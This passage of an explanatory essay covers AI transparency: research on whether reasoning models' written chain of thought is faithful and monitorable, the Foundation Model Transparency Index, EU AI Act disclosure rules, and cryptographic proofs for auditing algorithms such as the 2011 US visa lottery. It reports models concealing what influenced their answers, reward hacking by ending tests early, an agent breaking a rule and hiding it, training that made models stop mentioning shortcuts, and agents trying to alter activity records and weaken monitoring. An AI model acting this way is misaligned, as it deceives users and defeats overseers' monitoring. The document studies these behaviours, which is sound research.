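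Users often see less than the model wrote. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the raw reasoning, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read all of it. A summary is quicker to read but can omit a remark that would have worried the reader. Sometimes the model writes out no reasoning to summarize. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that OpenAI says it did not intend this.

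### Testing with a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't easily observe that reasoning, so they usually look for inconsistencies in the model's written steps and answers.

In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. In such a test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. Suppose the hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer on 40 of 100 questions. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint may not have affected those answers. Researchers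 also have to allow for chance, since answers vary even without a hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model at the time, mentioned the hint in about one case in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The other texts weren't necessarily false, since a model can write a sound argument for C without mentioning that the user suggested it. But someone who reads only that argument can't tell whether the model would have made it without the suggestion.

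Researchers can also alter the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, it probably did not depend on that half. If someone changes 408 to 418 in the multiplication above and the model still answers 12,648, it must have reached the product some other way. If a paraphrase changes the answer, the answer depended on the exact wording in a way that a reader would miss.

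*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on standard test questions, without artificial hints or inserted mistakes. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and supports each with a different argument. For example, it might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

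Later work often measures monitorability, which differs slightly from faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model's written reasoning could misdescribe how it adds and still reveal that it plans to cheat. Conversely, *Lie to Me* cites research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

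### Faults that the text exposed

Written reasoning has often revealed misbehaviour that the model's answer or actions did not. In 2025 OpenAI studied an AI that ended a program's tests early so that the program would seem to have passed. Naru News reports that a monitor that saw only the AI's actions caught this trick 60% of the time, and one that also read the reasoning caught it 95%.

The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an example that arose without a planted temptation, in an agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, a site for data scientists. When one of the agent's tools returned something unexpected, Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its instructions and concealed this from the user. In its written reasoning, the model identified the rule, noted that it could comply by refusing, and discussed the concealment. The post calls this "scheming-lite",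 a term that may suggest too much about the model's motives. But a layperson who saw the reasoning could have understood that the answer was misleading.

These results look much better than one mention in four. This may be partly because a model can follow a hint without any work but has to plan how to get round a set of tests, and the plan tends to appear in the text. The figures come from different models and kinds of test, so they are not conclusive. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described reading a model's reasoning as a promising way to spot an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also warned that this opportunity might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions affected it.

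### What happens when training penalizes the text

If a model's reasoning reveals that it is cheating, an obvious response is to penalize such reasoning in training. To estimate the effect of such pressure, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any product. In that run, the model could earn rewards through shortcuts that did not solve the task (reward hacking), and the training put direct pressure on its written reasoning.

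Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

It helps to turn these percentages into cases. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts:

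| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by about a tenth. The use of hacking-related words fell much more, which suggests that the remaining mentions became briefer or less explicit. Anyone monitoring the run by counting those words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably increased.

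This can happen without the model intending to deceive. A model can avoid a penalty on text about shortcuts either by not taking them or by not writing about them. If shortcuts still earn a reward, training favours taking them without mentioning them, because the model then gets the reward and avoids the penalty. In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of hacking-related text stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

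OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalized another model's reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating. The penalty thus removed evidence of how much cheating remained. According to Naru News, researchers therefore urge developers not to penalize reasoning heavily in training, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

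### Less monitorable models in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI still found that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and that models struggled to control what they wrote in it. But on 2 December AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

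AISI measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working, rating difficulty by the time a student good at competition maths would need. Earlier models managed problems of up to about 6 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra managed problems of about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can also evade monitoring?").

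*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* arrives at a similar figure with a broader set of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere from 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of them. The same researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

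A model's written reasoning is informative because the model needs to write it to solve the problem. Readers can follow a 30-minute maths problem if the model has to write out every step, but they may see only the answer if it can solve the problem without doing so. Maths problems are self-contained, though, and solving one without written steps does not show that a model could plan a long project that way when each step depends on the result of the last.

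AISI also tested how well models could leave certain content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use. The trend isn't steady. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

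OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both abilities to ordinary ways of improving models. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI admits that both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, since neither shows that a model conceals anything. It still expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

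People disagree somewhat about how much of this is the developers' choice. Mills mentions a report that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write the 2025 warning that readable reasoning might be fragile. If OpenAI is right that better prediction alone reduces the need to write out reasoning, developers could slow the decline by avoiding certain techniques, but could hardly stop it without giving up some improvements.

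AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning. Real incidents offer some support for this view. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

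### One text or a thousand

Few people read much of this material directly. A researcher whom Mills cites says agents produce so much of it that people can't realistically monitor them without AI. AISI says that one AI system typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. The experts' work is largely building these monitors, measuring how often they miss something and investigating what they flag.

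The error rate determines what a reader can conclude when the text does not mention a suspected influence. Suppose that an influence such as a hint affects half of a model's answers, and that the reasoning never mentions it when it had no effect. A mention then settles the question, but silence is harder to interpret:

| Share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the influence | Chance that the influence was at work if the reasoning is silent |
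|---|---|
| 25%, as in the 2025 hint test | 43% |
| 64%, as at the end of Google's run | 27% |
| 89%, as at the start of Google's run | 10% |

When the rate is lowest, reading a text that mentions no influence barely changes the initial estimate of 50%, but when the rate is highest, it is fairly reassuring. An expert can measure the rate for a particular model and task by planting influences and counting how often the model mentions them. A layperson with only one text cannot tell which row applies.

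Experts with many texts can also make use of a low rate. If a fault affects ten answers and each text has a 25% chance of revealing it, the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. An expert looking for a recurring fault will therefore probably find it, even though most of the texts don't mention it. This calculation assumes that each text reveals the fault independently of the others. If training has removed a whole subject from the reasoning, as in OpenAI's experiment, reading more texts will not help.

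Experts also cannot assume that a rate measured in a test will hold in use. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

A layperson can still benefit from reading a single text. She may notice that the model misread her question, used an outdated price or broke a rule she had set, and she can check for such errors without knowing whether the text is complete. But a fluent argument can also make her feel that she knows why the model answered as it did, and that feeling is a poor guide to whether she understands the model.

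Suppose a user asks a chatbot which of two phones to buy and mentions that she already likes the first. In its written reasoning, the chatbot compares batteries and cameras, then recommends the first. She would learn more about whether her remark changed the recommendation by asking again in several new conversations without the remark than by studying the reasoning more closely.

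## What AI companies disclose, and who finds it useful

The developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, disclose information mainly by publishing documents. Some also release their models' weights, but the documents are all that most people could read. There are four main kinds:

- A model card describes one trained model: what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. Margaret Mitchell, who criticised Rotterdam's welfare model, proposed the format with several colleagues in 2019. It chiefly addresses programmers who are choosing a model.
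- A system card covers a whole product, including the safeguards around the model, and often reports tests for dangerous abilities. Its usual readers are researchers, regulators and journalists.
- A training-data summary lists the kinds of data that went into a model and where they came from.
- A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the model. Companies write it for all their users, and it contains almost no technical information.

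These documents sometimes contain information that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon, for instance, disclosed the training run in which penalizing a model's written reasoning hid the model's shortcuts. But the company chooses what to include, and readers can seldom check whether it is accurate.

How useful a disclosure is can depend on what the reader already knows. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes a passage from Meta's model card for Llama 4 as a rare disclosure about the environmental impact of training. Meta estimates that training caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions on a "location-based" count and 0 tons on a "market-based" one. The first count reflects the power grids that supplied the electricity, while the second credits Meta for the clean energy it buys. Someone who doesn't know these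 terms could easily conclude that training caused no emissions. A specialist would pay more attention to the first figure but could not check it, because Meta did not disclose how much energy the training used. Nor could a specialist estimate the emissions from people using Llama 4, since Meta published no detailed usage figures.

Model cards also leave out simpler facts. Wan and colleagues gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture, although many of these companies publish a model card or technical report.

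### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Wan and colleagues' paper is the third edition of an index that has scored AI developers on transparency since 2023. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to show whether the industry was becoming more transparent and to encourage companies to share more. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.

The index has 100 indicators, and a company earns a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

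The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports that addressed every indicator, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

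The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Without the top three, the average would have been about 30. Scores also varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
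| Which products, companies and governments use the model | 29% |
| How the company acquired its training data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |
| Usage policy | 69% |
| Safeguards for people and businesses using the model | 75% |

Companies were most open about safeguards for the people and businesses using their models, and least open about their training data. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters to anyone comparing models, because a model trained on the answers may do well without being able to solve similar problems. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them.

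Wan and colleagues attribute some of this secrecy to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and some to competition over computing power. But IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, so a company can disclose this information if it wants to. The example is less encouraging for the largest models, because IBM estimated the total cost of its model at about $10 million and probably had less to lose by describing its methods than a company that had spent far more.

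### How much of the fall was real

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by about 17 points in 2025. Much of the fall could come from changes in the index, although Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's researchers, treats it as a change in the industry. The researchers kept only nine indicators the same, adapted 36 and introduced 55, and they raised the standard for several. For example, a company could previously earn a point for stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model to have.

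The set of companies assessed also changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), all 14 companies in that edition submitted their own reports. Two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit reports in 2025, so the researchers may have missed information that the companies would have supplied. The 2025 edition also added xAI and Midjourney, the two lowest scorers.

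Scores for individual companies still suggest some real decline. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost two to six points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The clearest evidence comes from AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Working out how many of the 17 points reflect such losses would require scoring both years' disclosures by the same rules.

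Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists no edition later than December 2025. The figures in that edition describe models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They can look newer because Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, cites them from a separate publication, Stanford's 2026 *AI Index Report*.

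### Points for disclosure

The index measures whether companies publish information, and nobody tests whether readers can understand that information. The first two editions considered whether companies described risks so that laypeople could follow, but the short definitions of the 2025 indicators do not mention this. A company can also earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

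The index also barely measures technical transparency. Releasing a model's weights earns one point out of 100. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all did so and averaged about 30, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. Researchers who want to study a model's computation would still gain more from Alibaba, though Writer would be more useful to a business that wants to know what a model cost to build or what data it learned from.

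Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best. The four in the index (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on a model, whereas consumers are less able to use details about training data. All four companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. But Google, Meta and OpenAI did that too and averaged only about 35, so self-reporting doesn't explain the whole gap.

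### What 400 people wanted

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked people what they wanted to know about generative AI and whether they could find that information. Their preregistered survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and covered 250 end-users, who used generative AI in their main role; 94 builders, who developed AI or worked on products that used it; and 56 policymakers, who worked in or advised on regulation.

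Participants rated the importance of 13 features. Six were things a person might see while using a chatbot: a label identifying AI output, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, a statement of what the system should not be used for, sources, and the company's hidden instructions to the model. The other seven concerned the system and the company behind it: training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental effects, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to complain or seek redress.

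Participants also reported whether the tool they used offered each feature. The researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, then calculated the gap for each feature by subtracting the percentage of people who said it was available, leaving out anyone who didn't know. If people rated the importance of sources at 90, and 60% said their tool provided them, the gap would be 30.

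| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance, 0–100 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average reported availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Gap | 35 | 19 | 23 |
| Current practice reflects their needs "very well" | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly smaller gaps of 17 for builders and 22 for policymakers.)

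The groups rated the features as about equally important, so nearly all the difference between their gaps comes from how available they thought the features were. Companies publish system cards for everyone, but most end-users had never heard of them. End-users who had heard of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 among builders. The groups therefore differed much more in awareness than in how useful they found the cards, though the end-users who had heard of them are probably more technical than the rest.

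Builders, end-users and policymakers all cared most about accuracy and the privacy of their data. Builders were more likely than end-users to want to understand how AI works, and policymakers cared more than the other groups about training data, social effects and independent audits. End-users valued sources more than the other groups did. In a discussion with 20 end-users, participants also wanted to know where companies stored their data, and one asked who would hold the companies responsible.

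People rated every feature about 4 or more out of 5 for importance, so the ratings don't show much about their priorities. A second exercise is more informative because people had to pick the three features most useful to them in a particular situation. When end-users imagined asking a chatbot about a persistent headache, 74% chose sources, 66% an explanation and 44% a statement of the system's limits. Only 22% chose information about training data, 6% public documentation and 4% an independent audit. Even builders choosing a model for a product picked explanations, confidence and sources more often than any of the technical documents, although 31% picked training data.

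Some of the features people wanted most are hard for them to verify. In the headache exercise, the sample explanation was the chatbot's own statement that it had reviewed medical articles. Language models can misdescribe how they reached an answer, as Claude did with 36 + 59. A sample confidence statement of "96%" is useful only if such answers are right about 96% of the time, which a user can't tell from one answer. Sources are easier to check, because anyone can open one and see whether it supports the claim.

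The groups are hard to compare because people reported on whichever tool they used, and nobody checked what those tools offered. Builders may have been better at finding the same features, or they may have used better-documented products. In addition, 121 participants did not know whether their tool had had an independent audit, and 97 did not know whether public documentation existed. Leaving out these participants makes the availability figures look more certain than they are.

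The researchers also recruited the groups differently. They found 290 people through the survey site Prolific, including most of the end-users, and 110 through professional networks, including most of the policymakers. The paper is inconsistent about how the builders were recruited, but judging by the totals, many of them probably came through the networks too. People who know researchers working on transparency may be unusually familiar with system cards. The sample is also far from global, since 68% of participants lived in the United States or South Africa.

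Even so, the gap between 28% and 53% is too large to be due to chance at this sample size. It supports the claim that experts gain more from current disclosures than laypeople do, at least by their own account, since the survey did not test whether anyone had understood a card. But policymakers, many of whom are not engineers, were nearly as satisfied as the builders, so knowing that the documents exist and having a professional reason to read them may matter as much as technical skill.

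### How the EU's AI Act divides information

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, gives different information to different audiences. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about welfare benefits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many of these rules in July 2026. The dates now in force are:

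| Audience | Information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities and certification bodies | A technical file on each high-risk system | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Organisations that use a high-risk system | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| Companies building on a general-purpose model | Technical documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
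| The public | A summary of a general-purpose model's training data | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| People who encounter AI or its output | A notice that they are dealing with AI, or a label on a deepfake | 2 August 2026 |
| People affected by certain decisions | An explanation from the organisation that made the decision | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice probably 2 December 2027 |

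The public summary covers the subject that Wan and colleagues found companies were most secretive about, so it could noticeably improve future scores. But all the models in the 2025 index were on the market before August 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for such models.

The notices for users were required sooner. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses that they apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Under the amendment's one exception, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks that identify text, images, audio and video as AI-generated. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that this delay does not apply to the other notices.

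The starting date for the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is less certain. The amendment did not postpone it, and EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who demanded an explanation before then probably could not get one under the Act, though she might still have a claim under the GDPR.

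Agent Liability EU's guide for businesses, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains that the Act's right to an explanation, unlike the GDPR's, also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. A bank therefore could not avoid explaining a refusal by having an employee approve it. The bank, not the system's developer, must provide the explanation, but it depends on the developer's instructions for the information it needs. If those instructions leave out how the system weighs an applicant's data, the bank may have little to pass on.

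Two other changes could weaken these explanations. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now organisations only have to support staff in developing that knowledge. High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep using an old scoring system indefinitely.

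### What the public does not receive

The AI Act largely reflects the claim that technical detail is for experts. It gives the fullest information to authorities and business partners, and gives the public summaries, notices and explanations. This is sensible for an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her, since a technical file would probably help her no more than the formula that the CJEU considered insufficient in CK's case. The file may still help her indirectly, because bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, can obtain documents through the supervising authority if they need them for their work.

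Smith and colleagues object to calling the notices "transparency" and propose the narrower word "disclosure", because telling people they are talking to a machine may give the impression that the law has dealt with the larger problem. Their survey supports them. About a third of policymakers ranked knowing whether something was AI-generated among the two things that mattered most to them, but only 13–15% of end-users and builders did. The Act has therefore started by giving users information that few of them considered most important. The table does not include sources or indications of confidence, which users wanted much more.

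Wan and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires little public disclosure from the developers of general-purpose models. Most of the companies in their index have signed a voluntary code of practice that encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare for others. Signatories scored 11 points higher on average than the other companies, but the code appeared too late to have caused the difference.

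The amendment also reduced the public information about systems that developers judge not to be high-risk even though they serve a purpose on the Act's list. Developers must still register these systems in an EU database, but the amendment removed two items from the information they have to enter. They must also document their reasoning, which national authorities can ask to see. The stated justification is that shorter entries are more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk, but they also give outsiders less information for questioning a developer's classification.

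This division may most disadvantage experts who do not work for an authority or a business partner. Independent researchers and journalists could understand a technical file, but the Act does not list them among its recipients. The reporters who found the biases in Rotterdam's model would still have to rely on freedom-of-information requests, which generally apply to public bodies and not private companies.

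## Letting experts check on the public's behalf

Under the EU's AI Act, an authority can read the technical file on a credit-scoring system, while a rejected applicant gets an explanation and can complain. Paul de Laat proposes a similar division for automated decisions in general. Experts would inspect the systems, and everyone else would rely on their findings but keep a right to challenge decisions. This requires a good deal of trust, and some computer scientists have looked for ways to require less.

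*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016) argues that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. It is not sufficient because most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. A machine-learning system's code contains the learning method but not the rule the system learned. Readers also can't tell whether an agency used the published code in their own case. Disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can prove certain facts about a program while keeping the program secret. The article's main example is a lottery for US visas.

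### The visa lottery of 2011

Each year the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. A computer puts the applicants from each country in random order, and the department selects a set number from the top of each list. It selects more people than there are visas, because some withdraw or are found ineligible.

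In May 2011 the department annulled that year's draw. CBS News reported that 90% of the winners had entered on the first two days of a 30-day registration period. In its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011), the State Department blamed a computer error and admitted that the results were not the fair, random selection the law required. About 22,000 people already believed they had won, according to IEEE Spectrum, and a few of them sued without success. The department held a new draw from the original entries. A memo from the department's deputy inspector general, *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011), identified errors in how the department had both selected and notified people.

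The rule for the lottery was already public, since Congress had written it into a statute. Publishing the program as well would not have let applicants check the draw, because the program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would have picked different winners if anyone ran it again. The department also couldn't publish the applications, because applicants want to keep them private. Some would-be immigrants suspect that the US government picks favourites. Winners may face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as a reward for collaboration, so they have a strong interest in being able to show that the draw was random.

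### How to prove a draw without revealing it

Kroll and colleagues would first make the draw repeatable. The program would calculate all its random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the same program, applications and seed would get the same winners.

In a toy version, each applicant has a number. The program multiplies that number by the seed, divides the result by 11 and keeps the remainder. The applicant with the lowest remainder wins.

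| Applicant's number | Remainder with seed 7 | Remainder with seed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 10 |

Applicant 8 wins with a seed of 7, and applicant 3 wins with a seed of 4. Anyone who can choose the seed, or try several and keep the best, can choose the winner. The seed must therefore come from outside the department, after the department has fixed everything else. Kroll and colleagues suggest a public ceremony with dice or numbered balls, perhaps combined with numbers from nonprofits or from the applicants. Physical draws can be biased too. The 1969 US draft lottery, which selected men by birthday, favoured some months over others.

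To fix the program in advance without publishing it, the department would use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It would run the program's code and a secret random key through a standard mathematical function and publish the short string of characters that results. In practice, nobody can work out the code from the string, and the department can't find a different program that produces the same string. If a court later orders the department to hand over the code and the key, anyone who receives them can recalculate the string and compare it with the published one. If the department refuses or claims to have lost the key, the court can assume that the evidence would have hurt the department's case.

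The last tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. The friend takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

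Cryptographers can construct such proofs for any computer program. In the lottery, the procedure would work like this:

1. The department publishes a commitment to its program well before the draw, and a commitment to the applications once registration closes.
2. A public ceremony determines the seed.
3. The department runs the program, announces the results and publishes a proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications and the seed, gives those results.
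4. If someone disputes the draw, a court or auditor can order the department to reveal the program and the applications.

### A valid proof of a faulty draw

This procedure would not necessarily have prevented the failure of 2011. If the department had committed to its faulty program, the program would still have favoured early entrants, and the proof would still have been valid. The proof would have shown only that the department followed its program. Kroll and colleagues leave it to an oversight body that can read the code to determine whether the program does what the law requires.

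The department could also have proved that particular facts made no difference, as a lender might prove that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's sex were changed. In 2011 it could not have proved this about the date of entry, so asking for such a proof would have exposed the error, though somebody would have had to think of asking.

| Claim about the draw | What would settle it |
|---|---|
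| The department changed nothing after it saw the seed | The commitments |
| The program and applications produce the announced winners | The zero-knowledge proof |
| The department did not choose the seed | The public ceremony |
| The program carries out the statute | Experts who read the code |
| Every entry belongs to a real applicant | Methods from secure electronic voting, which are harder to apply |
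| A lottery is a fair way to distribute visas | Political debate |

The claim about real applicants matters because the department could enter invented people and give their places to anyone it liked.

Most applicants could not check the proof by hand, so they would need software and would have to trust whoever wrote it. But the department would not get to choose who writes it. Unlike with an inspection by one official auditor, a university, a newspaper and a foreign government could each write a program to check the proof and publish the result without asking permission.

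Proofs are much harder to produce for a neural network than for a lottery, because the work grows with the number of calculations. In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, while keeping the weights secret. The pass itself takes about a second. At that speed a company could prove a disputed answer or a random sample, but not everything a chatbot writes. Many models are far larger, and proofs for them would take longer. Credit-scoring models are tiny by comparison, so a credit agency could probably prove every score.

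Such proofs could let outsiders confirm that X runs the ranker it published, which they now have no way to do. X could commit to the published version and prove that it produced a given person's feed. Kroll and colleagues mention a similar problem in US elections, where officials have often used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the version that examiners had approved.

The proofs are less useful for judging whether a learned rule is any good. A statute specified what the State Department's program should do, but nobody writes down in advance the rule that a machine-learning system will find. Kroll and colleagues accept that policymakers would have to decide which properties the system must have before a company could prove that it has them.

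### Audits and design records

*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code. Suppose an employer proves that its hiring program would treat every applicant the same if their sex were changed. The program rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, which is true of 10% of the men and 30% of the women. It therefore rejects women three times as often, even though the proof is correct. An auditor would notice the difference by comparing the results for men and women, much as reporters did in Rotterdam.

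Kroll and colleagues call audits based only on inputs and outputs the least powerful way of examining software. They cite a study that found that changing a user's stated gender changed how often advertisements for well-paid jobs appeared, but couldn't identify the mechanism. That makes the problem harder to fix, but without the audit nobody would have known about it.

They also doubted whether US law would let an employer correct a biased program after an audit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates passed. Kim reads the ruling more narrowly. In her view, the city took something away from identifiable people because of their race, which an employer does not do when it revises its program for future applicants. If she is right, the law leaves plenty of room for audits. The Regulatory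 Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that she now wants broader regulatory oversight of algorithms in addition to anti-discrimination law.

In his 2018 article, Kroll puts less weight on proofs and more on how developers work. He rejects complexity as an excuse for inscrutability, because aircraft are very complex and their makers can still give strong guarantees about them. Engineers in such fields start from properties that must always hold. For example, part of the wing must respond when a pilot moves the corresponding control, so engineers install several motors in case one fails. Kroll would have experts examine the records of such work and distrust any system that seriously affects people but has no such records. An expert could also reject a credit model that relied on applicants' clothing, even if well-dressed people did repay more often, because dressing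 well doesn't make someone creditworthy.

Amsterdam's Smart Check would have done well in a review of its documents, but its results were disappointing when the city tried it on new applications. The example shows that a bad model can have good records. It doesn't refute Kroll, who also wants developers to test systems in the real world.

His argument is harder to apply to general-purpose language models. A developer can require that a model never delete a user's files without permission, and can test for this, but nobody knows how to give the kind of guarantee an aircraft maker would. The models' inscrutability is a choice in the sense that companies chose to build and sell them, but that doesn't mean anyone could have designed an equally capable model that experts understand.

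### Trusting a model as patients trust a doctor

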